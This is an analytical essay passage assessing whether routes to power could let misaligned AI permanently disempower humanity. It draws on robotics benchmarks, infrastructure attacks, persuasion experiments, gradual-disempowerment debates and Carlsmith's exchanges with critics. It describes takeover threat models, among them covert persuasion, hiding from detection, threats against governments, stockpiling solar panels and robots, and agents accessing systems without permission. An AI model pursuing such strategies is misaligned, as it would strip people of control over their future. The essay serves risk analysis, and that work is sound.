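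GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Household chores were much harder. Across 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

Simulations can overstate how well robots perform, but results on physical robots are also improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

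Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several such tests. On the five tests Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, for about $12 each. That is a long projection from three months of data, and Playground sells robot evaluations. It also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

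A power-seeking system could use robots like these without hacking them if they followed its instructions. DeepMind has released a test of hundreds of harmful requests that look like normal ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. An attacker able to try thousands of new requests might still find one that worked.

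### Manual controls

Power stations, waterworks and dams use industrial control systems, which are computers that operate switches, pumps and valves. The official record of attacks on these systems shows that people on site can limit the damage. In December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut off about 225,000 customers, by the US government's count. Staff went to the substations and restored the supply by hand within hours.

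Ten years later, in December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. Poland's national computer emergency team reported that grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heating stayed on.

In April 2025, someone opened a valve over the internet at a small dam in Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed. The release did no damage, and Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The case supports Carlsmith's view that machinery is easier to control when fewer people are around it.

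People carried out all three attacks, and none gave the attackers lasting control. Manual controls are one reason, but they work only if an organisation keeps enough staff trained to use them. A company that automates a plant to save on wages has a reason to cut those staff.

A 2023 US Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

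Some weapons already need little supervision after launch. In 2021, a United Nations panel described drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. Armies have a reason to want such weapons, because the drones can still attack when an enemy jams their data links. Without a link, though, the owner can't call a drone back, and a power-seeking system couldn't redirect it. The system would have to interfere with the drone before launch or control the people who launched it.

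### Whether thinking is the bottleneck

An AI system that couldn't use existing machinery might try to invent something better. Carlsmith thinks this could take a lot of time and money, because some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

Soares thought these needs would hold back a very capable system much less. He argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the bottleneck on a decisive strategic advantage is very likely "cognition (of a deep and high-quality variety)". His main example was molecular machines, working devices the size of large molecules. The ribosomes in every living cell build proteins by following genetic instructions. Soares therefore thought a mind with sufficient mastery of proteins could design such machines and use existing biology to make them, with hired people doing the laboratory work.

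He also argued from history that physics has turned out to be "full of exploitable hacks", such as using electricity to light every home or splitting atoms to release enormous amounts of energy. A much better thinker might find more. This is a reason not to assume that today's technology is near its limits, but it doesn't show how many experiments the next discovery would take. Physicists needed a great deal of laboratory work and industrial effort to make use of nuclear fission.

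Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about the value of partial success. Soares wrote that getting 90% of the way through the reasoning behind a molecular machine would not produce one with 90% of the impact. Carlsmith answered that many technologies start out bad and improve. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further work. Soares accepted that an almost successful design could be useful for many things, but not for the decisive act he had in mind.

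Their disagreement affects the chances of correction, because technology that improves in stages will give people weak early versions to notice and time to respond. If the technology works only once its design is complete, people may see no sign of it until the machine is finished.

Carlsmith was more persuaded by another of Soares's comparisons. Soares expected to achieve things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not achieve with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found it plausible that a model with ten times as many weights as another could similarly think much better. He also agreed that nanotechnology and biotechnology often seemed "uniquely scary". But neither of them could measure the gap between building human-level AI and building a system that could design such technology using little more than its mind and readily available tools, and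 Carlsmith wanted to know how Soares's views would change if that gap were large.

### What AI has discovered, and how long it took

Mathematics is the best evidence of what thinking can achieve without a laboratory, because a proof needs no materials or test subjects and a computer can check it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

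Protein science is closer to Soares's example. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Working out a shape used to take months or years of experiments, so in this case thinking did replace a lot of physical work. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about 50 years. Designing a working machine is also a different task from predicting a shape. Soares pointed out that a model can become very accurate about most of a protein's atoms without getting better at the few that determine whether a design works.

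Automated laboratories could let an AI system run its own experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

An earlier automated laboratory had more trouble interpreting results than handling materials. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. Chemists who re-examined the results argued that its software had misinterpreted the measurements and that none of the materials was new.

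Medicines take much longer because companies have to test them in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for treating lung scarring and a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company says it went from the target to a drug candidate in about 18 months. It began a Phase 1 trial in early 2022 and dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. On that schedule, testing in people will have taken around eight years, about five times as long as the design work.

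A power-seeking system would not need a regulator's approval, so it would face less delay than drug trials do. But some of the delay in trials comes from waiting for physical processes. If a disease worsens over a year, it takes about a year to find out whether a treatment slows it.

Suppose a project needs 40 rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks. Better reasoning might cut the number of rounds to five and the total time from 80 weeks to ten. Running several experiments at once might save more time, but each remaining round would still take two weeks, and someone or something would have to carry it out. Soares is right that better thinking can remove much of the work, but the evidence so far supports Carlsmith's view that some of it would remain. A technology that a system could get right on the first attempt would be an exception, but no AI has yet produced one of the kind Soares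 describes.

### Destruction and threats

Carlsmith's last mechanism is destructive capacity. If people were trying to stop an AI system, or competing with it for resources, harming them could serve its objectives. It could also do great harm by neglecting things that people need but it doesn't, such as clean water.

A system that could cause destruction might gain more by threatening it than by causing it. A government might hand over money or leave a system running to avoid losing its power grid. But the threat would reveal that the system existed, ending any secrecy it depended on. The government would also have to believe that the system could carry out the threat, and that giving in would prevent the damage instead of inviting more demands.

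Deterrence works poorly against an AI system. A nuclear-armed state avoids attacking another partly because the victim would know where to strike back. Carlsmith notes that an AI system may have no "return address". It has no capital city or population to protect, and it may have copies in several countries, on computers whose owners know nothing about it. A victim might also mistakenly blame a rival state and retaliate against it.

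Carlsmith lists other advantages that AI systems might have in an armed conflict. Disease doesn't affect them, and they can keep backup copies of themselves. People have the advantage of having built the world's infrastructure for their own use. Tools and vehicles suit human bodies, and millions of workers keep power stations, mines and chip factories running.

An AI system that destroyed human society too early could lose its own supply of electricity and spare parts. It might prepare by collecting solar panels, chips and a few robots to maintain them. Solar panels can last for decades, so a small group of machines might survive for a long time. Making new chips would be far harder, because a chip factory depends on suppliers all over the world. The AI system's dependence on human workers would protect people less as robots took over more of the work.

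### How hard extinction would be

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the policy institute RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely succeed, but they could not rule out extinction either. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, so even an enormous disaster would probably leave survivors.

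They found nuclear war less likely to kill everyone than an engineered disease or climate change, because existing arsenals are probably too small. The disease would probably miss some isolated communities, which an AI system would then have to find. Changing the climate enough to make the planet uninhabitable would require industrial production on a huge scale, which people would have time to notice.

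In all three cases, the RAND researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, control important physical systems, get people to help or keep them from noticing, and then survive without people to maintain it. Meeting all four conditions would be very difficult. But Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only that people permanently lose control, which could happen without extinction. RAND's work is therefore better evidence about extinction than about how much destruction a system would need to cause to force people to obey.

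Disease depends more on specialised knowledge than the other two routes do, and AI models can supply that knowledge. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this knowledge helps people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices then attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025.

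Access to the AI models made no significant difference to the main result. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance. Because so few people finished in either group, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

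The trial suggests that an AI system would struggle to get skilled laboratory work from the first people it hired, even with good instructions. It is weaker evidence about trained scientists or automated laboratories, which already have the practical skills that novices lack. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and later ones may explain practical work better or spot mistakes from photographs.

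Developers now treat their newer models as more dangerous than those in the trial. In September 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November, it judged that its more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

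## Persuasion, politics and authority handed over by choice

An AI system with no weapons or factories could still gain power if people who already had power took its side. Carlsmith lists social influence separately from paying or threatening individuals because social influence changes what whole institutions do.

### Five kinds of social influence

Carlsmith names five ways a system might influence society, openly or in disguise. He doesn't say what would stop each one, but all the institutions involved have some way to resist.

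An AI system could manipulate political and moral debate, which takes place largely in the press and on social media. Carlsmith's example is Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, when Russian operatives posed as Americans online. After the vote, the platforms closed the operatives' accounts, and US prosecutors charged 13 Russians in 2018. Political opponents can answer an argument much sooner, without needing to find out who is behind it.

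An AI system could steer science towards ideas, designs and automated machinery that would be useful to it. Journals and funding bodies ask other scientists to review results and proposals, but some reviewers now rely on AI. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. Repeating an experiment is a stronger check, because a false result usually can't be reproduced. But a reviewer looking for errors would find none in a design that works as promised and also helps the AI system later.

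Lobbying, winning over regulators and blocking monitoring would all affect the law. The US communications regulator received about 22 million public comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Software can clearly flood a consultation, but regulators don't have to count comments as votes, lobbyists in many countries have to register, and courts can overturn a rule that lacks a proper basis.

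Carlsmith also thinks a system might weaken the institutions that would otherwise respond to it, by spreading confusion and mistrust or by compromising banks, governments and police. If a rumour starts a run on a bank, the central bank can lend it money, and many governments guarantee deposits. Nobody can guarantee public trust in an election authority in the same way.

Finally, a system could back particular candidates, companies, dictators or terrorists. In December 2024, within two weeks of the vote, Romania's constitutional court had to annul the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had come first. A dictatorship may have no court able to overrule its leader, so a system that gained the leader's trust might not need to persuade anyone else.

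### How well AI persuades

AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of chats unrelated to politics.

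AI did better than every group, even though the human experts had plenty of help. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

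| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply had 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The advantage might be smaller in speech, where a listener can't take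 in 300 words at once.

AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, they increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

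These participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against the user's existing view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

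Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions did show a small effect from covert persuasion, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the result. The researchers estimate that people who received the covert argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation,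 compared with 212 in the open one.

Some users noticed, and on average they rated the covert chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A system that argued harder would probably change more minds but would also be easier to detect.

Velez and colleagues kept the instructions deliberately mild and did not train the model to be more persuasive, so the experiment does not show the largest effect a determined system could have. But they also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect even smaller effects on an issue such as abortion.

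### From changing opinions to gaining power

Changing someone's opinion does not by itself give an AI system power. To gain power through an election, the system would have to reach enough people, change their minds in a way that lasted until they voted, overcome the other side's campaign and then get what it wanted from the winner.

Suppose a system could persuade one voter in twenty to have a 14-minute conversation with it, and these conversations had the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Average agreement among all voters would rise by about 0.65 points (0.05 × 12.9), and several months later it would still be about 0.1 points higher (0.05 × 1.9). A change that small can decide a very close election, as 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency in 2000. But a system could not rely on the election being close, and its opponents could use AI to persuade the same voters.

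Victory would also put a person in office. The new president or minister might not know that an AI system had helped, and might ignore its wishes even if they did. The system would still need continuing influence over that person, through a threat, a payment or their trust.

An AI may therefore gain more influence by advising people who already have power than by campaigning. Chatbot users seldom raise politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But an official who asks an AI model how to word a regulation has raised the very subject the model would need to influence. The model can answer at length, and the official may lack the time or knowledge to check its claims. Neither experiment tested this kind of advice, so its effects may not be as small as those of the covert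 chatbot.

### Power that people give away

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about chimpanzees to illustrate how people could give AI power because it is useful. Scientists create chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan winning political campaigns. But they don't care about being helpful for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

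Carlsmith thinks people would find it increasingly hard not to use the chimpanzees. In a pandemic, people would face strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Candidates and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals that accepted it. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated at first, people would consult them in more and more places, and some chimpanzees would eventually find an opportunity worth taking.

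In the chimpanzee comparison, the animals don't have to break out of the laboratory, because people bring them opportunities for influence. The comparison is weaker if people can get the same benefits from something safer. Carlsmith also acknowledges that competition doesn't always make companies abandon safety. Drug companies compete, but regulation, legal liability and the market limit the risks they take. He leaves open how strong such limits on AI would be.

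Carlsmith allowed for a largely peaceful route to power, but Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who reviewed the report, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily. The criticism is fair, because most of Carlsmith's mechanisms involve a system taking, buying or earning things that their owners might hand over by choice. Levinstein gave the fifth premise a probability of 50%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

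Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people, and he accepts that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI if it knowingly chose to. A system that won people's trust by hiding its objectives would still be seeking power in a misaligned way, even if people gave it authority willingly. But if people kept giving authority to systems that had never sought it, they could lose control of their future without making the fifth premise true.

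### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to all of humanity. They first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Another is that the systems depend on people to keep them running. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has seen a society without it.

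Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century. If AI replaced most workers, that income would shrink, and so would people's influence over what companies produce.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue. If AI also did the work of police and soldiers, fewer people could refuse an order.

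Culture has had a similar limit. Beliefs spread from person to person, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that wrote, selected and spread ideas could keep such a belief going.

People might object at every stage and still find it hard to stop handing over authority. A company that required human approval for every decision would be slower than a competitor that did not, and governments would worry about falling behind other countries. Some remedies could also create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, its citizens would depend for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

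None of this requires an AI system to seek power. But if one did seek power, fewer people would be left to notice and refuse to cooperate.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that people could lose their wages and still own companies and other assets. Income that once went to workers would go to those owners, and governments could tax it. The critic therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

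This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. But if a few dozen owners and officials ran the world, nearly everyone else would still have lost control. They would have lost it to other people rather than to AI, which is a different danger from the one in Carlsmith's argument.

Defenders of the paper reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. One weakness of this example is that people noticed English monarchs losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II fled the country. If AI systems had to win that kind of struggle, their rise would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of human influence.

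The critic also asks why it would be bad to hand decisions over to well-aligned AI. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a better decision-maker might give them more of what they want. A gradual handover would also leave time to study problems as they appeared, with AI's help.

One of the paper's authors, discussing *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that good advice would always be enough. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, and each has a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they could not withdraw. The author is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation becomes easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

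Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that would speed up the loss of human influence but leave out resistance and anything else that would slow it down. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

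Jedlička is right that a society would be unlikely to lose control of its future without serious conflict. But resistance could become less effective over time. Strikes work because employers need workers, and soldiers' refusal to obey matters because armies need soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that these institutions will need people less, resistance would have the best chance of succeeding early, perhaps before most people saw a reason to resist.

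### Delegation so far

Organisations have so far given AI much more work than authority. At Anthropic, for example, people still supervised the research that Claude led. Some companies have also taken work back from AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The next year it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive acknowledged that cutting costs had lowered quality.

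Governments have also begun to experiment with handing authority to AI. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to prevent corruption. Opposition politicians called this unconstitutional. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system, so legal authority stayed with a person. The title alone is poor evidence of how much Diella decides.

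A bad decision to hand authority to software can last for years, even when the software is much simpler than the AI Carlsmith describes. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated formula, with little human checking, to calculate how much welfare recipients supposedly owed. The method was unlawful, and the government eventually agreed to repay or cancel more than A$1.7 billion in debts. Lawsuits, press coverage and political pressure stopped the scheme, but it took about four years.

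Some laws limit delegation directly. European Union data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right protects people only if the human who reviews a decision has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the computer's output.

Even companies that sell AI have proposed limits on its authority. In October, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that businesses should treat advanced models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He does not assume that the models are malicious.

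Companies already limit their employees' access and keep records of their activity. Nadella wants similar controls on models, to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A model might recommend a payment, but a person or a fixed rule would decide whether to send it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that the proposal has seven rules, including the emergency brake. The proposal also includes tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures, according to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*.

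The essay recommends these controls, so it is not evidence that companies have adopted them. Nadella writes that companies are already giving models access to their most sensitive data and letting them take critical actions. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in making customers comfortable with using more AI. An emergency brake would help only if a company had kept enough staff to manage without the model. Otherwise, its managers might keep the model running even after they began to distrust it.

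## Whether these routes add up to permanent disempowerment

An AI system that managed a company's budget would have some power, but people would still control nearly everything else. Carlsmith's fifth premise describes a far larger change, and getting to it from his list of mechanisms takes three claims:

- A route to power exists, such as a badly protected network or a website where software can hire people.
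- An AI system could use that route to gain some power.
- Gains like this would add up until nearly all humans had permanently lost control.

There is strong evidence that these routes exist, and growing evidence that AI systems can use some of them. AI agents have accessed real computer systems without permission, paid a stranger to deliver beer and changed people's opinions in conversation. But someone could accept this evidence and still doubt that such gains would add up to permanent disempowerment.

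### Why ten routes are not ten chances

Having more routes available can raise the chance that at least one works, but doesn't guarantee it. If each of ten routes gave misaligned systems a 10% chance of taking over the world, and the routes succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

Carlsmith's mechanisms don't fit that calculation. Many of them depend on secrecy, so a single discovery could block several at once. If all ten routes succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would be 10%. Few routes would lead to control of the world on their own. A system would probably need money, computing power and human or robotic labour at the same time, and each extra requirement makes success less likely.

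Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks its framing may instead lead readers to underestimate the risk. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how they would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

Lifland's point matters because people could defeat one system and still lose to a later one. As an illustration, if misaligned systems had a constant 2% chance of taking over each year, the chance of a takeover within 50 years would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The yearly chance would actually change as people and AI systems learned from each attempt, but the example shows why a good record of stopping individual systems would not be enough to make people safe.

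### What it would mean to lose control

An AI system can gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cured cancer would become rich and able to do more, but the patients would also be able to do more. Carlsmith's definition of power mainly describes the power to do things, so he needs a further argument about how AI systems would get or use that power to show that people would lose out.

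Bales describes three ways people might lose power. AI systems could dominate people by controlling their actions without any legitimate right to do so. They could leave people unable to build good lives from day to day. Or they could deprive humanity of its influence over how civilisation develops, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. People could lose power in one of these ways but not another. For example, they might live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they could no longer change.

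How far AI systems would go in seeking power depends partly on their goals. Control of civilisation would be much more useful to a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, than to one whose only goal is to give good advice about a share trade within the next minute. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop goals of the broader kind.

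Force might also be a poor way for an AI system to achieve its goals. People would probably fight back, using whatever AI they still controlled, and might form alliances with rival systems. Trade could take less effort and be safer. A much more powerful system could ignore human resistance, but it might also have little use for human labour, and therefore less reason to control people. Bales therefore finds the case for domination strongest when AI systems are powerful enough to control people but still need their work or are threatened by their opposition.

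An AI system that did not aim to control people could still harm them by taking land, energy or materials they need. Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how agents plan. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with enough money for a taxi can still catch the flight. Levinstein and Rushing think capable AI systems will usually seek this kind of power, the ability to reach a goal even when something goes wrong.

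Controlling the resources humanity depends on is a different kind of power, and it is not useful for every goal. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States because it would interfere with other things they want. Without knowing an AI system's goals and abilities, Levinstein and Rushing can't tell whether it would try to take over. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

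### China, Amazon and the chimpanzees

Aschenbrenner objected that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that they have not taken it over. In the review that Open Philanthropy published, he described China as a very misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also gave the example of Amazon, which has great power and does not share all of society's objectives, but which society largely manages to direct towards useful ends.

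Aschenbrenner saw society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep each other in check through competition, and he expected the same to happen with AI. He thought that people who object that an AI system could be much smarter than any country or company are assuming that one system would suddenly get far ahead of the others. He agreed that people would be doomed if somebody could build an advanced APS system in a garage while the rest of the world stayed as it was.

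Carlsmith replied that competition among humans has not saved chimpanzees from losing control of their future. He also imagined a world of powerful, evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks for a different website. None could dominate the others, but if no human organisation could compete with them, people would still lose control and the future would be devoted to clicks.

This is a good reply because competition protects people only if some of the strong competitors are on their side. China and Amazon are made up of people and depend on people, so some humans would still have power whichever of them gained from a conflict. Competition between AI systems would not guarantee that any humans kept power.

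The disagreement is therefore about whether people could keep up with misaligned systems. Carlsmith described two ways they might. They could build aligned APS systems that were just as capable, which he thought would be excellent but might be too difficult. They could instead rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, better computer security, control of computing power and existing armies. He expected these advantages to be temporary at best if misaligned systems kept improving.

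Carlsmith found some comfort in a world with many AI systems, at least if progress was slow. He expected people and misaligned systems to trade and bargain in complicated ways, and did not expect all the systems to unite against humanity.

Carlsmith also thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a complete takeover, whereas Carlsmith expected some to last. An AI system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, or persuade a company to act on its behalf, and people might come to treat this as one more unsolved problem. Governments already live with a great deal of fraud and organised crime that they can't eliminate.

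Whether small gains accumulate depends on how quickly people reverse them. Suppose that every year misaligned systems seized 1% of the world's wealth and people recovered a tenth of what the systems held. The systems' share would level off at about 10%, or at about 50% if people recovered only a fiftieth. It might not level off at all if the systems used what they already held to seize more each year or to make recovery harder. Uncorrected gains therefore make disempowerment possible but not inevitable, since crime has existed for thousands of years without criminals taking over the world.

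### Getting far enough ahead

Carlsmith also took seriously the possibility that one AI system, or a group, would gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. That possibility is central to Soares's view of the danger. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he contrasted an AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market with one that could wipe out humanity "in an afternoon".

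Carlsmith conceded to Soares that stories of gaining such an advantage through persuasion, economic output or conventional weapons "get harder to tell" without unlimited hacking. He added that the greatest danger might come from things nobody had thought of yet.

Soares answered that a few technologies were easily enough to support the argument. He listed unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and ways of exploiting physics that people don't yet know about. On this view, an AI system could do without most of Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms, so it hardly matters whether it can run a profitable café or win an election.

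Soares's answer avoids the problem of adding up small gains, but it makes the argument depend on technologies that no AI has yet produced. Readers who doubt that AI could develop them soon would have to rely on the ordinary routes, where Carlsmith himself finds the story harder to tell. The possibility of unknown dangers is a good reason to put the risk above zero, but it does not support any particular estimate.

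Carlsmith accepted that anyone who expects one actor to take over the world has to explain why no one has done so already. He answered that advanced AI could make technology far more powerful and speed up its development, so a lead of realistic size would give a much larger advantage than in the past. He also pointed to a long-term trend towards larger concentrations of power.

The faster power grows, the larger the advantage a head start gives. If everyone's military and economic power doubles every 20 years, an actor one year ahead of its rivals is about 3.5% stronger than they are (2^(1/20) ≈ 1.035). If it doubles every two months, a one-year lead makes the actor 64 times as strong as its rivals (2^6). The leader would still have to keep rivals from copying its technology, and nobody knows whether power will ever grow that fast.

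### What the path might look like

In his review, which Open Philanthropy also published, Garfinkel found it hard to picture how people would lose control by accident, except in dramatic cases such as everyone dying. He was unsure what the world would be like after people lost control, how AI systems would exercise their power, or how they would have gained it.

Carlsmith asked whether the world of economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer copies of human minds take over nearly all work, would count as disempowerment. He answered that it would depend on whether the copies counted as human and how far people had intended the change. He thought it would be a borderline case if people had lost their power through a long series of voluntary trades, even though most of them would not have wanted that result.

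Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment would come from one disaster or in small steps, with some systems taking a little human control one year and others taking a little more the next. Carlsmith thought small steps were possible but was more hopeful about slow versions, because people would have time to notice and work together to stop them. He gave the most weight to two other possibilities:

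- Some of the AI systems gain nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage.
- Over a short period, perhaps less than five years, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways, without a joint plan or a single disaster. Incentives, human disadvantages and failures to coordinate all push in the same direction.

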